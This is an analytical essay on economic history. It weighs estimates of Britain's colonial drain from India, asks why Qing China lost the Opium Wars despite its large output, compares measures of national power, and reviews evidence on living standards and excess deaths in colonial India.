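Published estimates of the colonial drain from India to Britain run from about 1 percent of Indian income a year to a total of 65 trillion dollars. Angus Maddison measured the drain as India's export surplus in his tables for the OECD Development Centre. Desai uses the Home Charges, taken from a monetary history by P. R. Brahmananda. Al Jazeera's *How Britain stole $45 trillion from India* gives Utsa Patnaik's total of 44.6 trillion dollars. Oxfam's *Takers not makers Methodology Note* (2025) relies on the 65 trillion dollar total that she published with Prabhat Patnaik.

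| Estimate | Method | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison, for the OECD Development Centre | Export surplus | 1868–1930 | 0.9 to 1.3% of Indian income a year |
| Desai | Home Charges | 1861–1899 | 1.1 to 2.3% of Indian income a year |
| Roy | Home Charges | Colonial period | Rarely above 1% of Indian income a year |
| Utsa Patnaik, in Al Jazeera | Export surplus, plus interest at about 5% to the present | 1765–1938 | 44.6 trillion dollars |
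| Patnaik and Patnaik | Britain's import surplus to 1836, then Indian budget spending abroad, plus 5% interest to 2020 | 1765–1900 | 64.8 trillion dollars |
| Oxfam | Takes the Patnaiks' total | 1765–1900 | 64.8 trillion dollars, with 33.8 trillion going to Britain's richest tenth |

The yearly sums behind the totals in the trillions are similar to other estimates. Patnaik and Patnaik count £597 million for 1837 to 1900, or about £9.3 million a year. Desai puts Indian income at £730 million in 1861 and £797 million in 1899, so the Patnaiks' average drain is about 1.2 percent of income. For 1765 to 1836 they count £270 million, or £3.75 million a year, which is 2.5 percent of the nearly £150 million that Roy gives for Indian income in the Company's early years.

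Nogues-Marco's *Measuring Colonial Extraction* uses a wider definition than these for the Company period, including oppressive land taxes and unproductive spending on the army and administration as well as unrequited exports.

### How £867 million became 65 trillion dollars

Without interest, the Patnaiks' two sums add up to £867 million. They apply 5 percent compound interest from the midpoint of each period (1800 and 1868) to 2020. This multiplies the earlier sum by about 46,000 and the later one by about 1,700, for a total of £13.39 trillion. The money taken before 1837 is less than a third of the original amount but 93 percent of the final total.

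The total depends heavily on the interest rate. It would be about £230 billion at 3 percent and about £104 trillion at 6 percent.

Some allowance for interest is fair, because a pound in 1800 bought far more than a pound today and its owner could have invested it. But money compounding at 5 percent for two centuries grows faster than any economy did over that period. By 1947 the Patnaiks' sum was already nearly 38 times the United Kingdom's GDP, more than any investor could have accumulated. Their total is what Britain would owe if the transfers had been loans at 5 percent and it had never made a payment, so it doesn't measure how much richer India would have been without the transfers.

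Another problem with the dollar figure is its exchange rate. Patnaik and Patnaik convert their 2020 total of £13.39 trillion at 4.84 dollars to the pound, the rate for most of the colonial period. At the rate Oxfam uses for November 2024, about 1.30, that total is about 17 trillion dollars. Utsa Patnaik's earlier total has the same problem. In an interview that Janata Weekly reprinted, she gives it as £9.2 trillion, which is about 12 trillion dollars at the modern rate.

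Oxfam calls the $64.8 trillion figure "debated" but still uses it. It assigns 52 percent to the richest tenth of Britons, in line with their average share of income, and converts the result back into pounds at the 2024 rate. This gives £26 trillion, almost twice the Patnaiks' total for the whole country. Using the same exchange rate for both conversions would give about £7 trillion, enough to cover London in £50 notes once, rather than almost four times as Oxfam calculates.

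### What Britain supplied in return

Roy argues that nearly all the money that left India in the nineteenth century bought something. India borrowed in London at lower interest rates than it could get at home, and it hired skilled people from abroad. He credits the railways with helping to end famines in the dry regions, and the imperial forces with protecting Indian merchants and workers abroad, from the Caribbean to the Pacific. Desai cites Maddison's finding that the colonial government increased the irrigated area about eightfold.

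The Patnaiks answer by breaking down the Home Charges. Officials' pensions and leave pay averaged only 12.7 percent of the total between 1861 and 1934, and government stores took another 10 percent. The rest was military spending and interest on debt that they attribute mainly to earlier military spending. India's sterling debt rose from £4 million in 1856 to £35 million in 1861 because Britain charged India for suppressing the rebellion. India also paid to compensate the Company's shareholders. The Patnaiks compare all this to a protection racket, in which it makes no difference that the racketeer provides some protection.

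That comparison fits the cost of the rebellion well, since a low interest rate does not help people who are paying for their own defeat. But it fits the railways badly, because an independent India would also have wanted railways and would probably have borrowed abroad to build them.

Roy concedes that the Indian budget paid for imperial wars until 1923, and that Britain kept Indians out of the top posts even though they would have worked for less. In *The Raj extracted $65 trillion from us* (2025), a newspaper reply to Oxfam, he adds that the colonial government spent too little on welfare and infrastructure and too much on the army. Desai follows Brahmananda in treating about half of the Home Charges as a transfer without return. That seems a reasonable guess, though nobody can know what an independent India would have spent on defence.

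Roy's estimate of the drain from Bengal after 1765 is too low. He counts only the profit the Company sent home, about £28,000 a year, because the Company paid the weavers for their goods. But it paid them with tax revenue, and the taxpayers got nothing in return. Roy assumes a profit of 5 percent, so counting the goods themselves makes the drain twenty times as large, or £560,000 a year. That is about 1.6 percent of Bengal's income by his own estimate. He is more convincing about how long the drain lasted. The historian Huw Bowen found that less than a fifth of the revenue went into trade, and that this share fell to zero well before 1783.

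### If India had invested the money at home

Desai estimated how much faster India would have grown if it had kept the drain and invested it. India's capital was worth about two years' output, so an extra 2 percent of income would have increased the capital stock by about 1 percent a year. In Brahmananda's figures, 1 percent more capital went with 0.12 percent more output. India would therefore have grown about 0.12 percentage points a year faster, or 0.15 at most. This amounts to a return of 6 percent in a simple formula:

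extra growth = share of income invested × yearly return

Other evidence suggests a higher return. *Human capital, unequal opportunities and productivity convergence* (Bharti, Gethin and colleagues, 2026) estimates returns of around 10 percent on spending on human capital, such as schooling. Gregory Clark calculated about the same return for Indian cotton mills in 1910, using the number of workers they actually employed. The table below applies the formula to 1820–1950, when the Indian subcontinent grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than the rest of the world. The 20 percent return is deliberately high.

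| Extra investment and return | Extra growth (points a year) | Part of the growth gap closed | Subcontinent's share of world output in 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 1% of income at 6% | 0.06 | 6% | 5.3% |
| 1% of income at 10% | 0.10 | 10% | 5.5% |
| 2% of income at 10% | 0.20 | 20% | 6.3% |
| 2% of income at 20% | 0.40 | 40% | 8.0% |

Even in the last row, India's world share falls by half from its 1820 level of 16 percent. At a 10 percent return, India would have had to invest an extra 10 percent of its income every year for 130 years to close the gap completely, which is at least four times the highest estimate of the drain.

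The table assumes that Indians would have invested all of the money, which Desai and Roy both doubt. Desai notes that India already spent about 1 percent of its income on gold and silver, which people hoarded. After independence, the new government used much of the sterling that Britain owed India from the Second World War to buy out British-owned businesses and import consumer goods. Roy adds that the Indian princes, who controlled their own budgets, did not invest more than the British did. This evidence is inconclusive, because the princes ruled under British supremacy and the spending of the sterling was a single episode after a war and Partition. However, the formula would understate the gain if new investment had brought new techniques with it.

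The drain looks more important in a comparison with Britain alone, because Britain received the money that left India. In Maddison's figures, the drain was 1.0 percent of Indian income and 1.3 percent of British income around 1870. If Britain invested the money at a 10 percent return, India would have done the same, and the flow was that large from 1820 onwards, then the drain slowed India's growth by 0.10 percentage points a year and sped up Britain's by 0.13. Together, these effects make up about a third of the gap between the two countries' growth in income per person from 1820 to 1913. This is an upper limit, since Britons surely spent some of the money on consumption.

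Indonesia is a useful check because the Dutch took a far larger share of its income than Britain took of India's. Maddison puts the Indonesian export surplus at 7.4 percent of Indonesian income around 1870 and 10.3 percent in the late 1920s. Yet income per person grew by 0.42 percent a year in Indonesia between 1820 and 1913, against 0.25 percent in India. Some of that growth went to European and Chinese residents. Average income among Indonesians themselves hardly changed between 1820 and 1870, a period that includes the decades when the Dutch government took crops and labour as tribute. It then rose by more than a quarter by 1913. Severe extraction may have held Indonesians' incomes down for two generations, but over the whole period their incomes grew at least as fast as Indians' did.

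Colonial transfers had a much larger effect on who owned the world's wealth. According to WID.world's *Colonial extraction and unequal exchange have shaped two centuries of North-South inequality* (2025), Europe's net foreign assets in 1914 were worth about 70 percent of its GDP. Nievas and Piketty (2025), in *Unequal Exchange and North-South Relations*, recalculate this with colonial transfers set to zero and every other flow unchanged. In that calculation, Europe ends up deep in debt, and South and South-East Asia own substantial wealth abroad. The size of the reversal is doubtful, because without the transfers Europeans might have imported less instead of borrowing more. Foreign wealth is a claim on output, so a country can gain or lose a great deal of it without any change in what it produces.

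### China paid less and lost more

Extraction was probably not the main cause of lost share, because China faced less of it than India but did worse. China never came under full colonial rule and paid only occasional indemnities, while India paid every year. Yet China's growth gap was 1.8 points a year, compared with 1.0 for India.

The indemnities were also too small and came too late to explain China's loss of world share. After the First Opium War, the treaty of 1842 required China to pay 21 million silver dollars, or about five cents per person. The large demands came half a century later, when China had to pay 200 million taels (a tael was about 37 grams of silver) to Japan under the 1895 settlement and 450 million to the foreign powers under that of 1901. By 1870, China had already lost nearly half of its 1820 share. The 1901 indemnity came to roughly one tael per person, spread over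 39 years with interest. At a 10 percent return, China would have had to invest an extra 18 percent of its national income every year to close its whole growth gap.

The payments weighed more heavily on the Qing state than on the economy, because the state collected only a small part of national income in taxes. They may well have crowded out spending on railways, schools or a better army. Foreign powers also held most of China's import duties to about 5 percent under the treaties after 1842, and foreign armies invaded it repeatedly. The comparison with India shows that a country can lose most of its share without a large drain, but not how China would have done without foreign interference.

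### Losing control of tariffs, schools and investment

Foreign rule could also slow growth without moving money abroad. India's government answered to London, and until the 1920s it could not use tariffs to protect the country's mills. It also set spending on schools, irrigation and the army without having to consider what Indian voters wanted.

Any single change to the budget would have had a modest effect. Moving 1 percent of national income from the army to schools, at the 10 percent return that Bharti and colleagues estimate, would have added about 0.1 percentage points to growth. They find that the link between such spending and productivity is especially strong for public education and in poor countries, so the effect may have been larger.

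Patnaik and Patnaik make the bolder claim that India could have imported technology and built modern industry well before Japan did if it had controlled its export earnings. Between 1860 and 1876 India's export surplus came to £135 million, while investment in railways and irrigation was only £26 million. India did earn enough foreign exchange to buy far more machinery, but its cotton mills already had British machines and got much less out of them per worker, so buying more would not have been enough. Japan also had its own government, which was determined to industrialize.

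Growth after independence in 1947 gives some idea of how much self-government mattered. Indian income per person fell slightly between 1913 and 1950, but Desai reports that it grew by 1.25 to 1.5 percent a year in the first thirty years after independence. The end of the drain can explain very little of this change, because the drain had already fallen to 0.9 percent of income by the late 1920s. Investing that amount at a 10 percent return would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. Control over schools and public investment may explain much more, but India was also recovering from depression and war, and the world economy was booming. Because other countries grew faster still, India's share of world output kept falling until at least 1973.

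## Total output or industrial capacity per person as the basis of military power

India and China both lost ground to Britain while their output was still large, which is awkward for the argument that total output is the basis of military power. The Indian subcontinent still produced something like a fifth of world output in 1765, when the East India Company gained control of Bengal's taxes. India's share was about 4 percent when it became independent in 1947. By Maddison's figures, China produced more than four times as much as Britain in 1840, during the First Opium War (1839–42), which Britain won.

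The war began after Qing officials in Canton seized and destroyed more than a thousand tons of opium, most of it from British traders. In the treaty that ended it, China ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to foreign trade and agreed to pay an indemnity. About seventy British soldiers and sailors died in battle, though disease killed many more.

In both countries, the decisive defeats came before most of the fall in output share. This counts against the third premise of the argument from the precedent, that losing share brought a loss of power. If output helped decide these wars, some feature of it other than the total must have mattered.

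### Rival measures of national strength

A country where almost everyone farms to feed their own family can have a very large GDP but little to spare for warships. GDP alone can therefore make poor, populous countries look stronger than they are, as Lind (2024) warns in *Back to Bipolarity*.

Political scientists have often used the Composite Index of National Capability instead. It covers the years since 1816 and averages a country's share of the total for all states on six measures: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. Lind lists some of its odder results. By this measure, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the 1970s, China was nearly level with the United States in the 1980s, and India was the third-largest power in 2007, far ahead of Germany, France and Britain.

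*Measuring national power* (2004) shows, with proofs and with data on the major powers, that averaging shares also produces errors when the group of compared states changes. In a made-up case with two indicators, country A has 10 million people and makes 50 tons of steel, while B has 50 million people and makes 10 tons. Each has an average share of 50 percent. If a country with 100 million people and no steel production joins the group, A's average falls to 45 percent and B's to 24, so A looks almost twice as strong as B although neither has changed. China, a populous country with little modern industry, entered the index only in 1860, because the index leaves out states that lacked regular diplomatic relations with Britain and France. The index therefore can't be used to compare China with Britain during the First Opium War.

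The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks GDP and the capability index share a deeper fault. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he argues that both count a country's assets and ignore its liabilities. A large population produces a lot, but it also has to be fed, policed and defended, and only what remains is available for use against other states. Nobody has good historical data on those costs, so Beckley uses income per person as a stand-in for how efficiently a country turns resources into power:

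strength = GDP × GDP per person

The last candidate is industrial output per person, regardless of size. By Bairoch's index, British manufacturing per person rose from less than three times China's in 1800 to sixteen times in 1860.

### China and Britain under each measure

In 1820, China had an output of 229 billion dollars and an income of 600 dollars per person, which gives it a score of about 137,000 on Beckley's measure. Britain had an output of 36 billion dollars and an income of 1,706 dollars per person, which gives it about 62,000. So China was 6.3 times as strong as Britain by total output, but only 2.2 times as strong by Beckley's measure. The table repeats the calculation for later years and adds a version that subtracts liabilities directly, counting them as 400 dollars per person for bare subsistence.

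| Britain as a multiple of China | 1820 | 1840 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Output above subsistence | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Output × income per person | 0.45 | 0.71 | 3.2 |
| Income per person | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

All of these figures come from Maddison's estimates. Of the measures compared, only income per person puts Britain ahead of China during the First Opium War. Beckley's measure shows a smaller Chinese lead than total output does, but it still puts China ahead in a war that China lost. By 1870 Britain was far ahead on Beckley's measure, although China's total output was still nearly twice Britain's.

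The result for 1840 is sensitive to the estimate of Chinese income. Beckley's measure amounts to multiplying population by the square of income per person, so any error in income counts twice. If Chinese income per person in 1840 is set at 470 dollars, the lower bound given by Broadberry and colleagues, Britain moves ahead of China by about 16 percent. The estimate of China's output above subsistence is even more sensitive, falling from 82 billion dollars to 29 billion, compared with about 43 billion for Britain.

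Squaring income per person is hard to justify from Beckley's own reasoning. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of his book by other scholars, quotes him describing a balance sheet on which he subtracts each country's liabilities from its assets. But his formula subtracts nothing and gives income per person twice the weight of population. An argument about the cost of feeding people doesn't justify a weight of exactly two.

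In *Methods of National Power Analysis* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Nicholas Kitchen objects more broadly to measuring power by any single number. Ships, money and diplomats have no common unit, and countries can't easily turn one into another, so the weights in an index are bound to be arbitrary. He also points out that Nigeria's GDP rose by 89 percent when it revised its national accounts in 2014, but no serious observer concluded that the country had become almost twice as powerful.

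Britain also drew on India's resources to fight China. Indian regiments served in the expedition, and the East India Company supplied steamers. Britain and India's combined output was about 70 percent of China's in 1840. But Britain had India's resources because the Company had already conquered much of India, so it remains to be explained how a country with less total output had won there a few decades earlier.

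No single government controlled India's large share of world output during the East India Company's conquest. As the Mughal empire broke up, the Company fought the successor states one at a time, with an army made up mostly of Indians and paid from Indian taxes. A figure for India's share in 1765 therefore covers a whole region and overstates the resources available to any one of the Company's opponents.

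### Tests against the historical record

Beckley tested his measure partly on four long rivalries in which one side had more total resources but the other scored higher on his measure: Britain and China from 1839 to 1911, Japan and China from 1874 to 1945, Germany and Russia from 1891 to 1917, and the United States and the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1991. He argues that in each, the country with fewer total resources but more left after costs prevailed. He then compared the measures on a much larger set of wars and lesser military disputes since 1816, and his measure predicted the winner more often than GDP or the capability index did.

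Beckley chose four rivalries in which GDP looked likely to fail, so they are a more demanding test of GDP than of his own measure. The dates also matter, because the German–Russian rivalry ends in 1917 and so leaves out Germany's defeat in the war of 1941–45.

The larger sample is unrepresentative of possible wars because governments usually avoid those they expect to lose. Winning may also be the wrong test of power. Kitchen calls it a fallacy to confuse power with its successful exercise. North Vietnam outlasted the United States, but few people would infer that it was the stronger country.

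Lind tests economic measures of power against a list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 that historians and political scientists broadly accept, rather than against war outcomes. For each decade, she divides a great power's score by that of the leading state (Britain until 1890, the United States afterwards). Total GDP and Beckley's measure both separate great powers from other countries fairly well. Income per person alone does not, because many small countries are rich and some great powers were poor.

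Her results also show that a country can be a great power with much less output than the leader. The median great power had 27 percent of the leader's GDP, and the middle half had between 17 and 45 percent. The Soviet Union kept up a military rivalry with the United States for decades, though at its peak it had only about 44 percent of American GDP.

China fits badly here as well. Lind's list of great powers doesn't include it until 1950, yet in 1820 it had more than six times the output of the leading state. On Beckley's measure, Lind's threshold for a great power is 8 percent of the leader's score, and China in 1820 had more than 200 percent. Either measure would make Qing China a superpower. Lind's evidence is better for distinguishing a great power such as France from a lesser state such as Portugal than for explaining the Opium Wars.

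Another objection to weighting by income is that low incomes can make armed forces less expensive to develop, build and field. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva makes this point in reply to one of Beckley's arguments about China. It was true of the Qing army, which had about 800,000 men on paper.

### Taxes, soldiers and guns

Around 1840 the Qing treasury's regular revenue was roughly 40 million taels of silver a year, worth about £13 million. The British government collected about £50 million from a population one-fifteenth the size. Britain therefore collected about 37 shillings per person, roughly sixty times China's figure of less than eight pence. Silver bought more in China, where a labourer's daily wage in silver was perhaps a sixth of London's. Measured in days of work, the British state still took about ten times as much from each person, although average income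 in Britain was only three or four times China's.

Local officials in China collected surcharges that never reached the treasury's accounts. People therefore paid more than the treasury recorded, but Beijing couldn't spend that money on a navy. Later emperors kept to the land-tax cap of 1712 because they feared that higher taxes would provoke rebellion. Britain relied more on customs and excise duties, which grew with trade and consumption. It could also borrow in wartime, because lenders trusted Parliament to raise enough tax to pay the interest. The Qing had no comparable public debt. In an emergency they drew on reserves, sold official titles and asked rich merchants for contributions.

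Revenue doesn't fully explain why the Qing lost to Britain, because the Qing had the larger army and, by some reckonings, the larger military budget in real terms. More than half of Britain's revenue went to interest on old debts, and its army, navy and ordnance together cost around £15 million. The Qing probably spent about £7 million on their forces, but Chinese wages were so low that this supported far more men than Britain had.

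Most of those men were scattered across the empire in small garrisons, where they also worked as police and guards. Reinforcements from other provinces took one to three months to reach the coast. A British fleet could sail from India in about the same time and then attack a different port before the defenders had marched there.

The Chinese forts had a lot of guns, but many were old, poorly cast and fixed to fire in one direction. British gunners could aim theirs more easily, and landing parties went around the forts and attacked from behind. Many Chinese soldiers still carried bows, spears or matchlock muskets, which they fired with a burning cord that rain put out.

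Most British warships in the First Opium War were wooden sailing vessels that differed little from those of Nelson's time. Steam mattered because it allowed the fleet to move inland along rivers. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer built near Liverpool for the East India Company, could work in about six feet of water and carried two heavy guns. In January 1841 it helped destroy a squadron of war junks near Canton. The following year, steamers towed the big sailing ships up the Yangzi against the current. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal, cutting the route that carried grain to Beijing. The Qing signed the Treaty of Nanjing less than six weeks later.

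Britain used only a few steamers in the First Opium War, and their engines and iron were a trivial fraction of its industrial output. Bairoch estimates that China's total manufacturing was still larger than Britain's in 1840, but no Chinese workshop could build a marine steam engine. In a short war over trade and access, the ability to make the best weapons mattered more than total output.

Better weapons didn't guarantee success. During the Second Opium War (1856–60), the Chinese rebuilt their forts at Dagu, which guarded the river route towards Beijing, and in 1859 they repelled a British attack. The British lost several gunboats and had over 400 men killed or wounded. A year later, an Anglo-French army of about 18,000 took the forts, marched to Beijing and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. The Qing's large population gave them large armies, but they needed most of those troops for the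 civil war against the Taiping rebels.

### Hoffman's tournament

The Industrial Revolution can't fully explain Britain's advantage in the First Opium War (1839–42), because Britain still relied heavily on sailing ships and cannon. The economic historian Philip Hoffman argues in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that Europeans had been pulling ahead in gunpowder weapons for centuries, while their incomes were not far above Asian ones. He attributes this to European rulers competing in something like a tournament.

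Two rulers can fight over a prize worth P, which might be territory, trade or glory. A ruler who takes part pays a fixed cost b for an army and a tax system, then chooses an amount of military resources, z, at a cost of c per unit. The cost c includes the political trouble of raising taxes. More resources improve the odds:

ruler 1's chance of winning = z₁ ÷ (z₁ + z₂)

Each ruler adds resources until one more unit costs as much as it is expected to win. If both decide to fight, this gives:

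total military resources = P ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

weaker ruler's expected gain = P × (c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂))² − b

Ruler 2 is the weaker one, with the higher cost. If the two costs are equal, each ruler expects to gain a quarter of the prize, less the fixed cost, so both may well fight. If ruler 2's cost is nine times as high as ruler 1's, ruler 2's expected gain before the fixed cost is only a hundredth of the prize. Ruler 2 will then probably stay out, and ruler 1 has no reason to keep a large army ready.

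Hoffman adds that armies learn by fighting. The more resources rulers put into war, the more chances they have to find a better gun, ship or drill, which their rivals then copy. Military technology therefore improves fastest where war is frequent, the prizes are large, rulers can raise taxes easily, and they spend the money on a technology that can still be improved a lot. New methods must also spread readily between countries. Western Europe met all these conditions for about three centuries.

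China usually met only some of these conditions. For long periods one dynasty ruled the whole country and had no rival of similar size. Its most dangerous enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were of limited use, so emperors had good reason to spend on cavalry. After the Qing destroyed the last major nomad power in the 1750s, they faced rebellions and border wars but no opponent that forced them to keep improving their artillery. India had frequent wars in the eighteenth century, but its rulers found it harder to raise revenue, and succession struggles made their hold on power insecure.

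Hoffman finds that guns became much cheaper relative to other goods in western Europe between the late Middle Ages and the eighteenth century, and that they were cheaper relative to food there than in Asia. These prices suggest that productivity in gunmaking grew rapidly long before the economy as a whole grew much. That would explain how a country could gain a military lead that doesn't appear in its share of world output.

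The political scientist J. C. Sharman disagrees about the timing. His *Empires of the Weak* (2019) argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over the large Asian states before the late eighteenth century, and mostly depended on local allies and on rulers who tolerated them. Some well-known wars fit this account. Zheng Chenggong, a loyalist of the fallen Ming dynasty, drove the Dutch out of Taiwan in 1662, and the East India Company had to beg the Mughal emperor's pardon after attacking his shipping in the 1680s. Europeans were stronger at sea than on land, which may partly reconcile the two views. Hoffman's model is most convincing for ships and artillery, the weapons that mattered on the Chinese coast in 1840.

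### Wars that size helped to decide

Income per person is clearly not a useful measure of military strength unless a country's size is also considered. Belgium was highly industrialized and richer per person than Germany in 1913, but the German army overran most of it within about three months in 1914.

Russia is a better test, because it was large, comparatively poor and counted as a great power throughout the nineteenth century. But it lost the Crimean War (1853–56) to Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire. Lind attributes the defeat largely to Russia's technological lag. Russia had no railway to the south, so carts took months to bring supplies to Crimea, while steamships supplied its enemies from the other end of Europe. Russia still kept control of its own tariffs and government after losing this limited war at the edge of its territory. Britain and France had no realistic way to occupy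 it.

Russia fought Germany in both world wars, and none of the measures fits both results well. In 1913 the two countries had almost the same total output, 232 billion dollars for Russia and 237 billion for Germany, but German income per person was about two and a half times as high. Germany defeated Russia in the First World War while also fighting France and Britain. In 1940 Soviet output was about 11 percent larger than Germany's, and German income per person was again about two and a half times as high. The Soviet Union won that war, and its army captured Berlin. Beckley's measure put Germany ahead by a factor of 2.5 in 1913 and 2.3 in 1940.

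The economic ratios hardly moved, but the outcome reversed. Allies explain part of this, since Britain and the United States sent supplies, bombed Germany and eventually landed in France. But the Soviet army had stopped the Germans outside Moscow and surrounded them at Stalingrad before most of the American supplies arrived. The Soviet state was also far better than the tsar's had been at taking resources from its people and using them for war. It had built an arms industry in the 1930s and moved more than a thousand factories eastwards in 1941. In 1942 it made more than twice as many tanks as Germany, despite having much less steel. This caused enormous human suffering, which a government that had to answer to its people might not have been able to impose.

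Total output mattered more directly between the two alliances. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain together produced more than twice as much as Germany, Japan and Italy in 1940, and their advantage was about three to one by Beckley's measure. By the middle of the war, both sides could make similar weapons, and the fighting had lasted long enough for quantity to matter, unlike the fighting on the Yangzi in 1842.

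### Power lost before share

A large share of world output helps a country militarily if its government can tax that output, its weapons are close to the best available, and it has time to mobilize. Qing China met none of these conditions in 1840, though it might have with more time and a different tax system. Even in 1913, China's output was 47 percent of America's, above the normal range for a great power in Lind's figures. But its income per person was about a tenth of America's, and foreign powers still set its tariffs by treaty.

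The third premise gets the order of events wrong for China's first defeats. By 1840 China had lost ground in income per person, public revenue and weapons, but it had not yet lost most of its share of world output. The premise fits the following decades better. Foreign powers imposed the largest indemnities in 1895 and 1901, after China's share had fallen by about two-thirds from its 1820 level. By then Britain alone had a larger surplus above subsistence than China. Slower growth in output per person could have contributed to both the early and late defeats, since British incomes had been rising while Chinese incomes stagnated or fell. But a government that tracked only its share of world output would have noticed the danger too late.

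## Living standards in societies that lost share

A country's share of world output was a poor guide to when it would lose wars, and it is not much better as a guide to how well its people lived. A falling share is a relative loss, meaning only that other economies have grown faster. An absolute loss, in which people have less to live on than before, can happen whether their country's share is rising or falling. China suffered both between 1820 and 1950. India's average income stagnated and then rose a little, but its death rate went up in some of the same decades.

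### Income per person

Bolt and van Zanden give newer estimates in 2011 dollars. To make these comparable with Maddison's, the table converts them to 1990 dollars by dividing by 1.59, Bolt and van Zanden's figure for American inflation between those years.

| Income per person (1990 dollars) | 1820 | 1850 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Maddison | 600 | 600 | 530 | 552 | 448 |
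| China, newer series | 673 | 540 | 594 | 611 (1900) | 503 |
| India, Maddison | 533 | – | 533 | 673 | 619 |
| India, newer series | – | 596 | 535 | 699 (1910) | 621 |
| World average, Maddison | 667 | – | 875 | 1,525 | 2,111 |

In both series, Chinese income per person was a quarter lower in 1950 than in 1820, but the timing of the fall differs. In Maddison's series, it fell between 1850 and 1870, the decades of the Taiping war. In the newer series, it fell by a fifth before the war and then rose by a tenth during the war, which killed tens of millions of people. Such a rise is possible, since the survivors had more land each, but it would not mean that welfare improved.

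The newer series also puts Chinese income in 1930 at about 636 dollars, only 5 percent below its 1820 level. Most of the absolute loss by 1950 therefore came from the Japanese invasion and the civil war, long after China had lost most of its share. Even if income had stayed at Maddison's 600 dollars, it would have fallen from 90 percent of the world average to 28 percent.

Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta's estimates for India start earlier than Maddison's and look worse. They put average income at 682 dollars in 1600, 622 in 1700 and 520 in 1820, a fall of nearly a quarter over the whole period. The decline began more than a century before the East India Company took control of Bengal, so colonial rule can't have started it, though it may have prolonged it. In the newer series, income also fell by a tenth between 1850 and 1870. It was slightly above the 1600 level by 1910, but had fallen below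 it again by 1950.

### What a labourer's wage could buy

Average income says little about the poor, so economic historians also calculate a welfare ratio:

welfare ratio = a labourer's yearly wage ÷ yearly cost of subsistence for a family of four

Subsistence here means roughly 2,000 calories a day per person from cheap foods, plus a little cloth, fuel and lighting. A ratio of 1 means one unskilled worker earned just enough to keep a family alive. Most records give only daily wages, so historians usually assume 250 days of work a year.

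Robert Allen and four co-authors calculated real wages for building workers in Beijing, Canton and the Suzhou–Shanghai area between 1738 and 1925. In the eighteenth century these workers lived about as well as those in the poorer parts of Europe, but far worse than those in London. Their real wages then stagnated until the late nineteenth century and rose slowly afterwards, changing little overall in two hundred years. On this evidence, Chinese labourers fell far behind those in London without becoming much poorer.

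Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, draw a much bleaker conclusion from largely the same wage data. They find that Chinese labourers earned about 50 percent more than subsistence in the early eighteenth century, that wages then fell, particularly as opium imports grew in the nineteenth, and that recovery began only after the 1949 revolution. But the data cover builders in a few cities, so they can't settle how living standards changed in a country where most people farmed.

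A study of China and four other regions disputes the common claim that about 90 percent of humanity lived in extreme poverty before industrial capitalism. It argues that GDP leaves out much of what people get from common land and their own plots. If a landlord replaces subsistence farms with a cotton plantation, measured GDP rises even if the former farmers go hungry. The study therefore relies on wages, height and mortality, and finds that wages and height fell and mortality rose as European powers drew each region into the world economy.

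Sullivan and Hickel find that labourers in India usually earned more than subsistence before colonial rule and often less in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The early wages are doubtful, because much of the evidence for the 1590s comes from the official norms in the *Ain-i-Akbari*. They also cite Allen's estimate, based on a survey of Bihar, that 23 percent of Indians lived in extreme poverty in 1810. In surveys from the 1980s, the figure was above 50 percent. Sullivan and Hickel's series has no data between 1810 and 1977, thirty years after independence, so it can't show how much of the increase happened under British rule.

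### Heights and death rates

Average height is a rough guide to childhood nutrition and disease. Sullivan and Hickel report that Chinese men became 2.2 centimetres shorter after the Opium Wars, and that Indian heights rose from the 1840s to the 1870s and then fell. The records often cover soldiers and prisoners, who may not have been typical. Gaining share evidently did not guarantee good nutrition either, since Europeans born in the 1850s were shorter than sixteenth-century Germans and Poles, at a time when Western Europe's share of world output was rising fast.

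The Indian death rates are more disturbing. Sullivan and Hickel take them from demographers' census-based reconstructions and calculate excess deaths against two standards of normal mortality.

| India | Life expectancy (years) | Yearly deaths per 1,000 people | Excess deaths, compared with India in the 1880s | Excess deaths, compared with England in the 16th and 17th centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
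| 1881–90 | 26.7 | 37.2 | – | 27 million |
| 1891–1900 | 22.8 | 44.6 | 21 million | 49 million |
| 1901–10 | 25.4 | 39.9 | 8 million | 37 million |
| 1911–20 | 21.9 | 44.2 | 21 million | 52 million |

The totals are 50 million and 165 million excess deaths. The larger one mostly reflects the gap between India's death rate and England's. Demographers think India's population hardly grew before colonial rule, which suggests that its death rate was already high.

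The smaller total is more informative, but it includes 21 million deaths for the 1910s, about the same as the toll of the 1918 influenza in India, which Sullivan and Hickel put at some 20 million. They follow the historian Mike Davis in blaming the unusually high death rate on malnutrition caused by British grain requisitions. That may explain part of the toll, but the virus also killed millions in countries Britain did not rule.

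Even excluding the 1910s, India had about 29 million excess deaths in two decades when, by Maddison's estimates, its income per person was rising. Labourers could starve while average income rose if their wages couldn't buy grain at famine prices, and epidemics killed many people who had enough to eat.

### The argument over India's famines

Tirthankar Roy disputes the link between these deaths and colonial rule. Tamoghna Halder objected in *Colonialism and the Indian Famines* (Developing Economics, 2023) that Sullivan and Hickel were writing about welfare and had only cited earlier work on what caused the famines. Roy replied on the same blog in *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (2023).

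He argues that the great famines of 1876–1900 struck mainly the dry Deccan plateau in the south and west, where the monsoon failed, although Britain ruled most of India. Famine deaths dropped sharply after about 1900, still under British rule. In his view, the state had until then lacked the means to stop a drought from becoming a famine. It later had railways to move food, irrigation canals, relief codes and better control of epidemics. He adds that caste discrimination kept many poor people from safe water during droughts, so cholera killed them.

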